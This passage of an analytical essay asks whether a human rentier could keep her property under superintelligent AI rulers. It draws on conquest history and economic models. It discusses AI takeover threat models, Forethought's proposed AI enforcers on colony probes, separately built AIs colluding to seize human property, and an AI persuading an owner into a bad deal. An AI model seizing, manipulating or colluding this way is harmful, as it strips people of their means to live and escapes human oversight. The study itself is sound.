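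The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast explained in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) how this changed after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II. Parliament took control of taxation and began to check how the Crown spent its money. Judges gained protection from dismissal. Parliament had also shown that it could remove a king, so later kings had reason to take the limits it set seriously. Lenders became willing to lend because the Crown had lost the power to default, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% interest on a loan in 1693 but only 3% on one in 1739.

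The comparison between kings and a superintelligent ruler is weak in two places. First, kings accepted limits because they needed money for wars, while a superintelligence would have little need to borrow from humans. Its limits would have to come from the people who built it, or from its own wish to be trustworthy. Second, the king's promises became credible because Parliament could punish him, and a single superintelligent ruler would have no Parliament. It could write a promise into its own code, but only it could check that the promise was still there.

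Humans might create something like a Parliament while they still had more power than the AIs. They could give the land register to one AI, the police to another and the power supply to a third, and have different companies build them, so that no system could seize property without the others' help. That would work only as long as the three didn't work together to seize it.

Parliament also mainly protected the property of people like its own members, who owned land and lent to the government. Over the next century and a half, it passed thousands of acts that enclosed common land, and many villagers lost the right to graze animals or gather fuel there. A council of AIs could likewise protect its members' property and still take hers.

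### An enforcer on every probe

Distance makes all of this harder. If someone seizes the teacher's galaxy, those in the nearest galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, and even then they would probably prefer to strengthen their own defences and let somebody else deal with the thief. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concludes that no system that relies on punishing wrongdoers across such distances can work. Enforcement therefore has to be local and in place before any theft occurs.

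Forethought, a research group, proposes that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent enforcer, named after Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only protects people from violence, theft and breach of contract. The enforcer would keep enough power to overrule anyone in the colony the probe founded. It would stop the colony from seizing space that belonged to others, and it would let no new probe leave without a copy of itself on board, so the rule would spread with the colonists.

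The same machine could make contracts between galaxies possible. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth wants copies of himself to exist in Andromeda, and Andy in Andromeda wants Earth to hold more "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Each agrees to supply what the other wants. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his own side of the bargain for 2 million years before he finds out. To prevent this, they could agree in advance to have an enforcer in Andromeda hold Andy to the deal. A local enforcer is also the most direct answer proposed to the commitment problem behind the teacher's claim to a galaxy.

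Her ownership of the galaxy would be limited, though. Forethought also wants the enforcers to stop colonists from creating astronomical amounts of suffering or doing anything that might destroy the universe, and perhaps to collect taxes. A commenter under "On Owning Galaxies" had similarly argued that an owner would do better to accept inspections and pay less. Full ownership would let her run torture simulations in private, and other people would object so strongly that she would have to pay an enormous premium for it. In Honoré's terms, she would have the right to exclude others but not the right to use the galaxy harmfully, much as with her house.

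The enforcers would need to be almost perfectly reliable. If a billion galaxies each contained a million settled star systems, and each system had its own independent chance of going rogue, that chance could be no more than about 1 in 1.4 quadrillion for even odds that none ever did. Identical enforcers wouldn't fail independently, because they would share any flaw. Forethought therefore considers using several designs, but adding designs makes it more likely that at least one has a flaw.

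Whether one design or several is better depends on how much damage a rogue colony could do. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every colony loses its protection. With ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies, the chance that at least one is flawed is nearly 10%. If a single rogue colony could destroy the universe, one design would be much safer. If it could only rob the owners nearby, ten designs would be better, because a single flaw would leave nine tenths of all property secure. The teacher's own chance of having a flawed enforcer is 1% in both cases.

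Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan without a guarantee that the enforcers would stick to their narrow job, since they could otherwise become the worst tyrants imaginable. It hopes engineers will eventually be able to prove that an AI will stick to its job. The plan also fails if anyone launches a probe without an enforcer, so somebody would have to control every launch from the solar system. Whoever did would already be close to being a single ruler, and could write the register of who owns which galaxy.

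The proposal also calls for legitimate authorities to be able to update the enforcers' rules, for instance after a vote, so that a mistake isn't locked in forever. But a message from Earth would take about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. The enforcer there would have to decide whether the institution was still legitimate when it sent the message, or whether someone had seized it and was using it to take the teacher's galaxy.

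## What happened to property after conquest and revolution

No society has had a superintelligent ruler, so both sides look at what human conquerors did to weaker owners. People who expect property rights to fail often mention the gold that Spain took from the Aztecs. Assadi thinks such cases are exaggerated. He told Filan that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and that total expropriation after a conquest is quite rare. Much of this is true of the first generation or two, but it is less true of later generations and of owners the conquerors didn't need.

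### Taking power and taking land

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast, concluded from three conquests that an AI with a modest advantage might take over even if it started with very few resources. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and held Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. The invaders had somewhat better weapons and more experience of conquest, but they spent much of their time fighting each other, and their enemies could kill them and sometimes had more cannon.

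Readers objected that the conquests in the Americas were mostly due to smallpox and other Old World diseases. One pointed out that Europeans couldn't conquer African states until the late nineteenth century, although many of those states had no better technology than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests may need a period of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. As he says, disease played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso only wanted ports, so his case doesn't show that a small force could have taken a whole empire that wasn't weakened by disease.

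These conquests are evidence about who gains power, but property can change hands much more slowly. Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey him by being a better focal point than his rivals. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. A conqueror who depends on that many local people has to let some of them keep some of what they have. One commenter on the talk added that the Spanish left most native power structures in place in the first years, because they didn't speak the languages and needed local elites to collect tribute.

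Afonso was selective as well. When he took Goa in 1510 he had its Muslim inhabitants killed, but the Hindu villages nearby kept their common fields, and a Portuguese charter of 1526 recorded their customs.

### Moctezuma's daughter and the lord of Coyoacán

Before the conquest, the Aztec emperor, his chief officials and the lords of individual towns held private land and received tribute and labour from commoners. The historian Charles Gibson traced what became of these nobles in *The Aztec Aristocracy in Colonial Mexico* (1960). The Spanish quickly seized the lands of priests and of nobles who had died in the fighting. Cortés made his home on the site of Emperor Moctezuma's palace.

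Moctezuma's daughter Isabel did better than most. According to *Doña Isabel Moctezuma Tecuichpotzin* (1994), Cortés gave her Tlacopan in 1526 as a perpetual encomienda, a right to tribute and labour from its people. Her Spanish husband, Juan Cano, thought she was owed far more. *La casa y propiedad de un señor mexica* (Kalyuta, 2009) describes the lawsuit he began in 1546 to recover the estates she should have inherited. He also claimed the viceroy's residence because it stood on the site of her father's palaces. The judges heard 29 witnesses, and her heirs were still asking for a review in the 1560s.

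Moctezuma's family eventually prospered. Spain acknowledged three of his heirs as natural monarchs with certain inalienable rights (Chipman 2005, *Moctezuma's Children*), and a man who had married into the family became viceroy of Mexico in 1696. So Assadi is right about the royal family, but Gibson says its success was not typical.

Don Juan de Guzmán Itztollinqui, the lord of Coyoacán, was a more ordinary case. He became lord in 1526 and helped the Spanish put down a rebellion. Royal decrees between 1534 and 1551 gave him a coat of arms and confirmed his private lands. In 1560 his town owed him 700 chillies, 700 tomatoes and the work of four servants every week, as well as fowl and firewood every day. The Spanish let lords like him live well because they needed them to collect tribute and deliver workers.

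By the later sixteenth century the Spaniards needed the native nobles less, because they had learned to control the towns directly or through hired men of lower rank, and epidemics had killed most of the people who paid tribute. In the 1680s rival claimants in Don Juan's family went to court over the inheritance, and the dispute continued into the mid-1700s. Meanwhile outsiders occupied the family's lands and houses, sometimes with the help of one of the claimants. By the late 1700s most of the property was gone. The last heir sued for thirty years, worked his passage to Spain as a sailor, lived as a carpenter in Madrid and died in prison.

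Spanish law favored the family for nearly all that time. *The Promised Land*, a review of historians' work on central Mexico, describes how Indigenous people used Spanish courts and appeals to the authorities to slow the loss of their land. But the king was too far away to restrain the settlers next door. In 1570, a group of nobles who had title to their land but not control of it wrote to Philip II, "The royal cedulas [decrees] favor us but they are not obeyed here."

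*Cacicazgos coloniales* documents that native chiefs in Mexico's Valley of Oaxaca kept land and high rank through the colonial period. By contrast, according to Chance, historians have usually described Mexico's noble estates as lasting from a few decades to two centuries or more and then declining for good.

Tlaxcala, the city-state that sheltered Cortés and supplied many of his soldiers, got better terms than the towns he defeated. The crown didn't hand it over to a Spanish encomienda holder, and in 1535 it promised never to give the province away. Tlaxcala sent several delegations to Spain over the next fifty years to defend its privileges. Two generations after the conquest, it still had its own Indigenous council and much of its land, though Spanish ranchers had moved in. The alliance did less to protect the old lords, who had owned most of Tlaxcala, than to protect the community as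 a whole. González Hermosillo Adams finds in *The novohispana indigeneous nobility and its retarction facing the indian town councils* that the new councils gradually cut back the lords' privileges.

### Rulers who wanted taxpayers

Around 1230 a courtier advised the Mongol ruler Ögedei to clear the farmers out of conquered north China and turn their fields into pasture. Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser who had served the previous dynasty, answered that taxing the land could bring in 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 bolts of silk and a great deal of grain every year. Ögedei let him try, and the revenue came in. Assadi told Filan this story and credited it to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, but it comes from Chinese biographies of Yelü, whose writers had some reason to flatter him.

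The farmers lived because, like the villagers in Olson's model, they produced something a ruler could tax, but many of them kept little property. Officials had counted about 8 million households in north China in 1207, and a Mongol census in the mid-1230s found fewer than 2 million. War and famine had killed many people, and others had fled or had become dependants of Mongol commanders and were not counted. In 1239 Ögedei sold the right to collect taxes to a merchant who promised to double the revenue. Large landowners fared better in south China, which the Mongols finished conquering in 1279. Khubilai Khan let most of them keep their estates, probably because he needed the south's grain and had too few Mongols to run the estates.

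Britain likewise ruled much of India through local princes because this was cheaper than governing directly. The British controlled the princely states' defence and foreign relations and left the rest to the princes. In 1947 there were still more than 500 of these states, covering about two fifths of the country.

That arrangement was less secure than Assadi suggests. Between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and then took the large kingdom of Awadh on the ground that its ruler governed badly. A large rebellion followed in 1857. The rebels lost, but in 1858 the British promised to respect the princes' rights and largely stopped annexing their states. The rebellion had made annexation look dangerous, and the princes who had stayed loyal to the British gained the most.

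Assadi cites Hyderabad as a dynasty that kept its position, and says it lost its property only in 1948, after the British had left. But its ruler, the Nizam, had already handed the rich province of Berar to British administrators in 1853 to cover the cost of troops. The Indian army took over the rest of his state in 1948, though he remained one of the richest men in the world. The new Indian constitution guaranteed him and the other princes an annual allowance, which Parliament abolished in 1971. By then the princes had no armies and governed nobody, and most voters had no reason to keep paying them.

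### English landholders after 1066

William of Normandy left English landowners with much less than Spain left the lords of Mexico, although he was much closer to the English in technology and religion than the Spanish were to the Mexicans, and claimed to be the lawful heir to the throne. In 1066 several thousand English landholders shared the country with the king, the great earls and the church. Twenty years later, when William's officials compiled the Domesday survey, Englishmen outside the church held only about 5% of the land. Fewer than 200 barons, nearly all from Normandy or its neighbours, held about half.

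William first took the land of men who had fought him at Hastings and let others buy theirs back. He hadn't planned from the start to take far more, but he did so after a series of rebellions. He had thousands of followers to reward, and he no longer trusted the English.

William the Conqueror kept the English system of landholding. A Norman's title to an estate usually depended on the title of the Englishman he had replaced, so the Domesday commissioners settled disputes by asking who had held the land in 1066. At Marsh Gibbon in Buckinghamshire, a man called Æthelric was paying a harsh rent for land he had once owned. Peasants mostly stayed where they were, because an estate without workers was worth little to its new lord.

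Norman lords went on building, farming and leaving land to their sons after the Conquest, although Assadi's argument suggests that robbing a whole class of owners would frighten the rest and damage the economy for everybody. Owners also carried on as before when Henry VIII took the land of about 800 English monasteries between 1536 and 1540. He gave most of the monks pensions and sold much of the land, and the buyers kept it even after his Catholic daughter Mary became queen. In both cases everyone could see who the victims were, and other owners shared in the loot.

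### One judge and two kinds of owner

US Chief Justice John Marshall reached very different results in two cases about how a change of sovereign affects property.

*Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) concerned land in Illinois. One side traced its title to private buyers who had bought from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in 1773 and 1775, and the other had bought from the US government. Chief Justice Marshall ruled for the government's buyer. He held that Native nations could go on occupying their land, but that only the European nation that "discovered" the territory, and later its American successor, could acquire it from them. "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny," he wrote. Of the bundle of rights, Native nations had the rights to use the land and keep most others off it, but no right to sell it freely and no immunity against the government. If they sold,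 they had to take the price the government offered, because no one else was allowed to buy.

Ten years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, Juan Percheman claimed 2,000 acres in Florida that the Spanish governor had granted him in 1815, before Spain ceded Florida to the United States. Marshall ruled for Percheman, reasoning that when a territory changes hands, people owe allegiance to a new government, but "their rights of property, remain undisturbed". He had mentioned much the same principle in *Johnson* and said it could not apply to Native peoples, whom he called "fierce savages".

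Percheman's case is the most encouraging precedent for the teacher. Percheman had no special skill to offer the United States and couldn't have fought it, but a treaty between two governments supported his claim. American landowners, some of whom had bought Spanish grants themselves, also had reason to want the courts to honour his paper title, because they held the same kind.

Even a recognised title could be expensive to keep. After the United States took California from Mexico in 1848, it made people with Mexican land grants prove their titles before a commission. They won roughly three quarters of about 800 claims, but the average case took 17 years, and many owners had to sell or mortgage land to pay their lawyers.

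### The Cherokee under Jefferson and Jackson

Marshall's rule in *Johnson* applied to the Cherokee, who in the early 1800s still held a large territory in Georgia and the neighbouring states. They owned the land in common, and families owned their farms and buildings. In Assadi's account, President Thomas Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming so that they could live on far less land and give up the rest. Assadi told Filan that he pictured this as a "semi-coerced sale", and thought it was economically rational though not necessarily just. He sees Andrew Jackson's later decision to remove them altogether as a costly departure from this policy, driven largely by racism.

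Jefferson's policy was harsher than this suggests. In a private letter of 1803 he wrote that he would be glad to see influential Native people run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then agree to sell land to pay them off. In 1802 his administration had promised Georgia that it would end Native title there as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. He also proposed moving eastern nations across the Mississippi, a policy that Jackson later carried out by force.

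The Cherokee did most of what Jefferson had asked. By 1830 they had a written constitution, a newspaper and productive farms, and some of them owned slaves. None of this made their land safer, and it may have made their neighbours want it more. Prospectors found gold there in the late 1820s, and Georgia extended its own laws over the territory and gave the land to its citizens by lottery. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall's court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and Jackson did nothing to enforce it. In 1835 a small group with no authority from the Cherokee government signed a treaty that gave up all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. In 1838 soldiers forced out about 16,000 people, of whom perhaps 4,000 died. The survivors held their western land in common for about sixty years,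 until Congress broke up that land as well.

Assadi argues that removal was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other Native nations stopped trusting American promises and fought harder. The war to remove the Seminole from Florida did last seven years, but settlers and cotton planters got the land, while federal taxpayers and soldiers bore most of the burden. Native nations also kept signing treaties with the United States until 1871, because they had nobody better to deal with. Similarly, if some AIs could gain from robbing humans while other AIs bore the damage, the teacher wouldn't be much safer just because AIs as a whole would lose.

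### Tasmania

Historians estimate that about 3,000 to 10,000 people lived in Tasmania when British settlers arrived in 1803. They belonged to several nations, each with its own territory. British law treated the whole island as the Crown's, and governors granted the best grassland to settlers for sheep. Within about thirty years, nearly all the surviving Aboriginal people were gone from the main island. The settlers had convict labour and didn't need Aboriginal workers.

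Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of conquerors benefiting from total expropriation, but he gets several facts about it wrong. The colonial government took about 200 Aboriginal survivors to Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast, where most died of disease. Assadi told Filan that the survivors went to Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic.

He also says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. But from 1830 the government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, did negotiate with Aboriginal leaders. In 1831 he promised one of them, Mannalargenna, that his people could stay in their own districts if they stopped attacking settlers. Aboriginal fighters had killed more than 200 colonists by then, so the colony had good reason to want peace. Once the fighting stopped, the colony broke the promise. This was a commitment problem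 of the kind Fearon described, because fighting had been the Aboriginal side's only means of enforcing the deal. In 1846 people on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, reminding her that they had not been taken prisoner but had given up their country under an agreement.

An Aboriginal community lives in Tasmania today, though Assadi writes that the Tasmanians "gradually died out". He did mention to Filan a small population descended from Aboriginal women and seal hunters. Many members of today's community descend from those women, and others from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born at the Flinders Island settlement in 1834. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. Since 1995 the state has returned some land, including the site of the settlement. By then, more than 150 years had passed since the seizure and society's moral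 views had changed.

### Russia from 1918 to 1921

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins an economy is "war communism", the policy under which Russia's new Bolshevik government nationalised industry, banned private trade and took food from peasants. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. His figures are about right. The industry and grain figures below come from the economic historian Alec Nove, and the city figures are rounded from censuses and contemporary estimates.

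| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of large-scale industry | 100 (1913) | 21 (1921) | 79% |
| Grain harvest, million tonnes | 80 (1913) | 46 (1920) | 42% |
| Population of Petrograd, millions | 2.4 (1917) | 0.7 (1920) | about 70% |
| Population of Moscow, millions | 2.0 (1917) | 1.0 (1920) | about 50% |

However, Russia was also fighting a civil war, just after losing a world war. The fighting cut factories off from coal in Ukraine, oil in Baku and cotton in Central Asia, and foreign powers blockaded the ports. Workers left the cities to find food or because the army conscripted them. Industry was already declining in 1917, before the government nationalised most large firms in mid-1918.

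The effects of expropriation itself are clearest in farming. The government took whatever grain it thought peasants could spare and paid them next to nothing, so they sowed less. Drought in 1921 then turned the shortage into a famine that killed about 5 million people. In March 1921 the government had switched to a fixed tax and let peasants sell the rest of their crop. By 1926 the harvest was close to its prewar level, and factory output was above it. Peace would have brought some of that recovery anyway, so nobody can say exactly how much of the collapse the seizures caused.

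The recovery helps show which seizures mattered. The state kept the large factories throughout, and the old landlords never got their estates back, but peasants and small traders could again keep some of what they produced. When Stalin began seizing peasants' land and grain at the end of the decade, another famine killed millions. Russia is strong evidence that robbing people who work wrecks an economy, but much weaker evidence that robbing people who live on rent does. The teacher is in the same position as the landlords.

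### Which owners kept something

The table compares the owners on four things that might have protected them.

| Owners | Did the new rulers need them? | Did they share a legal system? | Could they make seizure costly? | Did the rulers recognise them as owners? | What they had later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords of Mexican towns | at first | yes | hardly | yes | much of their land for two generations, usually little by 1800 |
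| Indian princes | yes | through treaties | somewhat | yes | states under British control |
| Farmers in north China | yes | no | hardly | barely | heavily taxed farms |
| English landholders | no | yes | they tried and lost | until they rebelled | about 5% of the land |
| Juan Percheman | no | yes | no | yes | a confirmed title |
| The Cherokee | no | partly | a little | only as occupants | other land in the west |
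| Aboriginal Tasmanians | no | no | for a few years | no | nothing |

Being useful to their new rulers protected people most, and that protection faded as the rulers needed them less. A shared legal system helped the lords of Coyoacán keep their property longer, but it didn't save the English landholders. Resistance won the Indian princes a promise that lasted as long as British rule, but in England it gave William a reason to take more land.

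Assadi expects the worst outcomes when a sharply separate and far more powerful society suddenly meets a weaker one. He also thinks conquerors take more when the gap in sophistication is wider. Tasmania fits this, but England doesn't, because the Normans had only a small advantage and took nearly everything from the landholding class. The British had a much greater advantage over Indian princes in 1900 but left them in their palaces. No pattern here is very secure, because there are so few cases and all of them were chosen to illustrate a point.

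A human rentier under superintelligent rulers would start out as a recognised owner. She would share a legal system with the AIs if they had entered the economy under human law. She would have no useful work to offer, and she could make seizure damaging for them only in the early years, if at all. That puts the teacher somewhere between Percheman and the English landholders. One difference was that William had followers waiting for land, while Florida had plenty of empty land as well as owners with titles like Percheman's. On that comparison, her house might be fairly safe, but her shares in the companies that own the data centres would be in as much danger as a good English estate was in 1067.

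### Why human conquerors may be a poor guide

Human conquerors were usually few. Cortés couldn't have farmed Mexico with a thousand Spaniards, and the British in India never numbered more than a few hundred thousand among some 300 million people. They left property alone partly because they couldn't replace the people who made it productive. The settlers in Tasmania didn't depend on the existing population, because ships kept bringing convicts and sheep. An AI that can copy itself and build robots wouldn't depend on it either.

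Conquerors and conquered also needed the same things to live. William wanted England's fields to go on growing wheat, so even the people he robbed could usually stay and eat. Every human ruler has needed breathable air, which a superintelligent ruler might not. Intermarriage gave some conquerors a reason to defend the property of the conquered. Isabel Moctezuma's Spanish husband fought for her inheritance because he and their children would share it.

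The weaker side could often appeal to a third party. Friars and royal officials in Mexico sometimes restrained the settlers, and Spain had an interest in seeing Percheman's claim upheld. A society of many AIs might contain some equivalent, but under a single ruler there would be no superior or equal power to appeal to.

Some differences favour humans. The Aztecs had no part in writing Spanish law or raising Cortés, whereas people are now writing the laws that would first apply to AIs and choosing how to train those AIs. Epidemics weakened the peoples of the Americas just as they needed to defend their land, and humanity may not be similarly weakened when it first deals with powerful AIs. Once AIs could build elsewhere, they might also have less use for a particular field than a Norman knight did.

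Humans could also lose their property much faster under AI rulers. The lords of Coyoacán took about 250 years to lose their land, so Don Juan died rich and his distant heirs ended up with nothing. Hanson imagined a society of ems, or emulated human minds, that lives through thousands of years in a single human year. If AI rulers lost interest in human owners after as many of their own generations as the Spanish did, the same person would go from rich to destitute within one lifetime.

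## Keeping legal title and losing the means to live

A rich human could become destitute without anyone breaking a law. The teacher could keep all her deeds and share certificates and still run out of money for food because of taxes, rising prices or a contract she signed.

The main argument for expecting AIs to protect human owners mostly doesn't apply to losses of this kind. Hanson and Assadi think an AI that sees others rob a human may fear being next. But an AI that sees a human fail to pay a land tax has much less to fear, because it owes the same tax and can afford it.

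### The hopeful case for owners

Trammell and Patel describe a future that is close to the best one for people who live off their investments. Today, extra machines are worth little without workers to run them, which holds down the return on capital. Once robots can do the work, a new machine stays useful however many others there are. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates to then be many times higher than 5%. The teacher could live on a small part of her income and reinvest the rest.

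In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that owners' share of income could rise a lot, perhaps to 60 or 70%, but thinks it would approach 100% only under very special conditions. In his model, people stop adding to their savings once the return, after the cost of replacing old machines, falls to about 3 to 5% a year. A shortage of land could push returns down that far, and so could rapid progress, because it makes last year's machines obsolete.

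If Albrecht is right, people who work would keep some of their wages, but the teacher doesn't work. Her fund would earn perhaps 4%. The land shortage that limited her returns would also make anything that takes up space more expensive.

### How long a fortune lasts

To see what she would need, suppose her wealth is 100 and earns 10% a year. Her living costs, which she pays at the end of each year, start at 2 and rise by 10% a year.

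In the first year she earns five times what she spends, yet the money runs out after about 55 years. Her costs rise 10% a year, the same rate the fund earns, so each year's bill uses up about 1.8 of the original 100. She would get little warning, because the fund would keep growing for 44 years, to about 1,325, and then fall to zero in the next 11.

| Yearly rise in living costs | Yearly levy on wealth | What happens to a fortune of 100 |
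|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | runs out after about 55 years |
| 10% | 3% | runs out after about 33 years |
| none | none | grows to about 15,100 in 55 years |
| none | 3% | grows to about 3,000 in 55 years |

The result depends on whether the price of necessities rises along with the economy. Her fund lasts forever if her costs rise by no more than 8% a year. At 8%, she earns 10, spends 2 and ends the first year with 108, so her fund grows as fast as her costs. The levy lowers that limit to 5%. If costs rise by the full 10%, a larger fund lasts longer but still runs out. A fund of 1,000 would last 550 years.

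The levy does so much damage here because none of the money comes back to her. If a government shared the revenue equally, anyone with less than average wealth would receive more than they paid. Trammell and Patel want their capital tax to do roughly this.

Most people would start much worse off than the teacher. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the poorer half of Americans own about 1% of the publicly traded shares that households hold.

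### Which prices would rise

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways for humans to lose economic power. In relative disempowerment, people's share of the economy shrinks, but they can still buy at least as much as before. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is enormously rich.

People can keep legal title to their property and still lose the means to live if they need something that richer bidders also want. Chairs get cheaper as robots get better at making them, but land doesn't, because nobody can make more of it and an AI may want to put a server there. Kulveit and colleagues expect AIs to compete with humans for land, energy and raw materials, while entertainment might become almost free. Someone could then have endless films to watch but be unable to afford food.

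Trammell and Patel put the share of the world's income that goes to land and other natural resources at around 5%. They say it could stay low for a long time, but they expect it to reach 100% eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. If the economy grew a thousandfold and the resource share rose from 5% to 50%, payments for resources would grow ten thousandfold. A fund that had only kept pace with the economy would then buy a tenth as much land as before.

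She could protect herself by owning the resources as well as the companies. A fund that held land and power stations would pay her more when land and power became more expensive. This is cheap now. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Anyone who owned at least as much land and energy as she used could ignore the price of both, unless somebody taxed her holdings.

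The Amish, who farm with horses within a far richer economy, show how this can happen among humans. Their neighbours haven't taken their farms, but land in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, has become so expensive that many Amish families have given up farming or moved to cheaper states. Humans priced off Earth would have nowhere habitable to move to.

People might still earn money from one another. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology writer Ben Thompson thinks people will still prefer human-made content and human company even when AIs can do every job. He may well be right, but if a singer's customers are all human, their payments only move money among humans. If everyone buys electricity from machines, humans as a group still need something to pay the machines with.

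Kulveit and colleagues also think markets might stop supplying some things people need. An insulin factory has to cover its running costs, and it may close if its human customers become too few or too poor. Savings don't help much if the goods people need are no longer sold. Flexible robot factories could reduce this risk by making small batches cheaply.

### Taxes and forced sales

Many economists like taxes on land because a landowner can't avoid them by moving the land abroad or producing less of it. A pure land tax depends on what the land could earn in its most productive use, however the owner uses it.

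Suppose the land under the teacher's house would rent for $3,000 a year, and a tax takes 80% of that, or $2,400. Then an AI company offers $60,000 a year to put servers there. Her tax rises to $48,000, though she still uses the land only as a place to live. She still has legal title and can sell for a good price, but the tax forces her to leave. A tax on matter would be harder to escape, since it might apply to the carbon in her own body.

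Trammell and Patel point out that nobody will want to own land if the tax on it is more than the land can earn. This limits what the state can collect, but it doesn't protect the teacher, because the limit depends on what the server company could earn from the land.

Compulsory purchase could have the same result. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private development that the city hoped would bring jobs and tax revenue. The city had to pay market value for the homes, so this wasn't expropriation in the sense used here.

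Paying owners market value works fairly well when a city takes one street, because they can buy similar houses nearby. It fails if a ruler buys every habitable place at once. The teacher might receive a fair price for her house and then find no houses left to buy.

An inalienable right would protect against both the tax and the forced sale. The law could give each person a home and enough energy to live on, and exempt both from tax and from seizure for debt. It would also have to stop the owner from selling them, to protect her from clever buyers. In Hohfeld's terms, she would gain an immunity and lose the power to transfer. Trammell and Patel discuss a milder version for money, a limit on how fast people may spend their savings, so that they don't use up the assets they and their heirs will always depend on.

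The history of inalienable property rights isn't very encouraging. Under an arrangement called a fee tail, landowners could keep an estate in the family for generations by denying each heir the right to sell it. But legislators could remove this restriction, and Trammell and Patel note that most Western countries abolished fee tails one to two centuries ago.

### Air that suits machines

A deed to a house does not cover the air around it. A commenter on one of Hanson's posts about Chalmers pointed out that oxygen corrodes metal, feeds fires and spoils lubricants, so machines might prefer an atmosphere without it. He imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove it. They would pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy it at the market price. He asked on what grounds 10 billion humans could object.

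They would have one vote in every 10,000, so they couldn't win. The offer is generous to people already alive, and the teacher would get free air until she died. But if people born after the vote couldn't afford air, humanity would die out within about a lifetime, even though no AI had stolen anything.

The same reader suggested that machines might cool the planet, because they run more efficiently in the cold and because growing ice sheets would lower the seas and expose new land. People who wanted a room at 25 °C would have to pay to heat it, and pay again for the heat that leaked out.

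Humans probably couldn't outbid the machines to keep oxygen in the atmosphere. If oxygen cost the AI economy 1% of its output and humans received 0.1% of all income, humans couldn't match the machines' gain from removing it even by offering their entire income. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who owns the right to decide. If every person had a veto, the machines would have to buy the consent of billions of people, some of whom wouldn't sell at any price.

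As a compromise, a ruler could maintain breathable air and livable temperatures in part of Earth or in a set of sealed habitats. These protected zones would take far fewer resources than preserving the whole atmosphere, but a sealed zone needs constant maintenance, and everyone inside would depend on whoever maintained it.

### Inflation, dilution and the wrong shares

Hanson's reader added that a little hyperinflation could wipe out humans' old wealth. That is true of wealth held as claims to fixed sums of money. If prices rose by 50% a month, after a year a fixed pension of $3,000 a month would buy what $23 buys today. Shares and land are safer, because their prices usually rise with other prices.

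Shareholders can also lose wealth if a company sells new shares for less than existing ones are worth. Suppose a company worth $100 has 100 shares and the teacher owns one. If it sells 100 new shares at $1 each, the company is worth $200 and her share is still worth $1. If it sells them to its AI managers at 20 cents each, the company is worth $120 and her share is worth 60 cents. Company law can give existing shareholders the first chance to buy new shares, but that helps only those who can afford them.

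A broad index fund protects her from the failure of any one company, but not if most of the growth happens in companies the fund can't buy. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, illustrates this with the landed aristocracy of Europe. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they seemed well placed to own the factories too. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, even in countries where nobody took their land by force.

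Millidge gives several reasons. Wealth came to depend on new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, which landowners didn't understand well. Most of the growth went to new firms, many of which grew by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Investors also couldn't predict how much a new business would be worth, and the founders kept much of the gain. AIs that started or ran new firms could benefit in the same way.

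Something like this is already happening on a smaller scale. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, and small investors mostly can't buy into those firms. They suggest making it easier for firms to go public and for small savers to pool their money.

One reader of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that kept their position, and most didn't. The families that kept it are still a reasonable model for a lucky human rentier. They lost most of their share of the economy but lived better than their ancestors, because food and clothing had become much cheaper.

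### A better persuader

The teacher could also sign her property away. An AI that could talk her into a bad deal wouldn't have to deceive her in any way a court would recognise.

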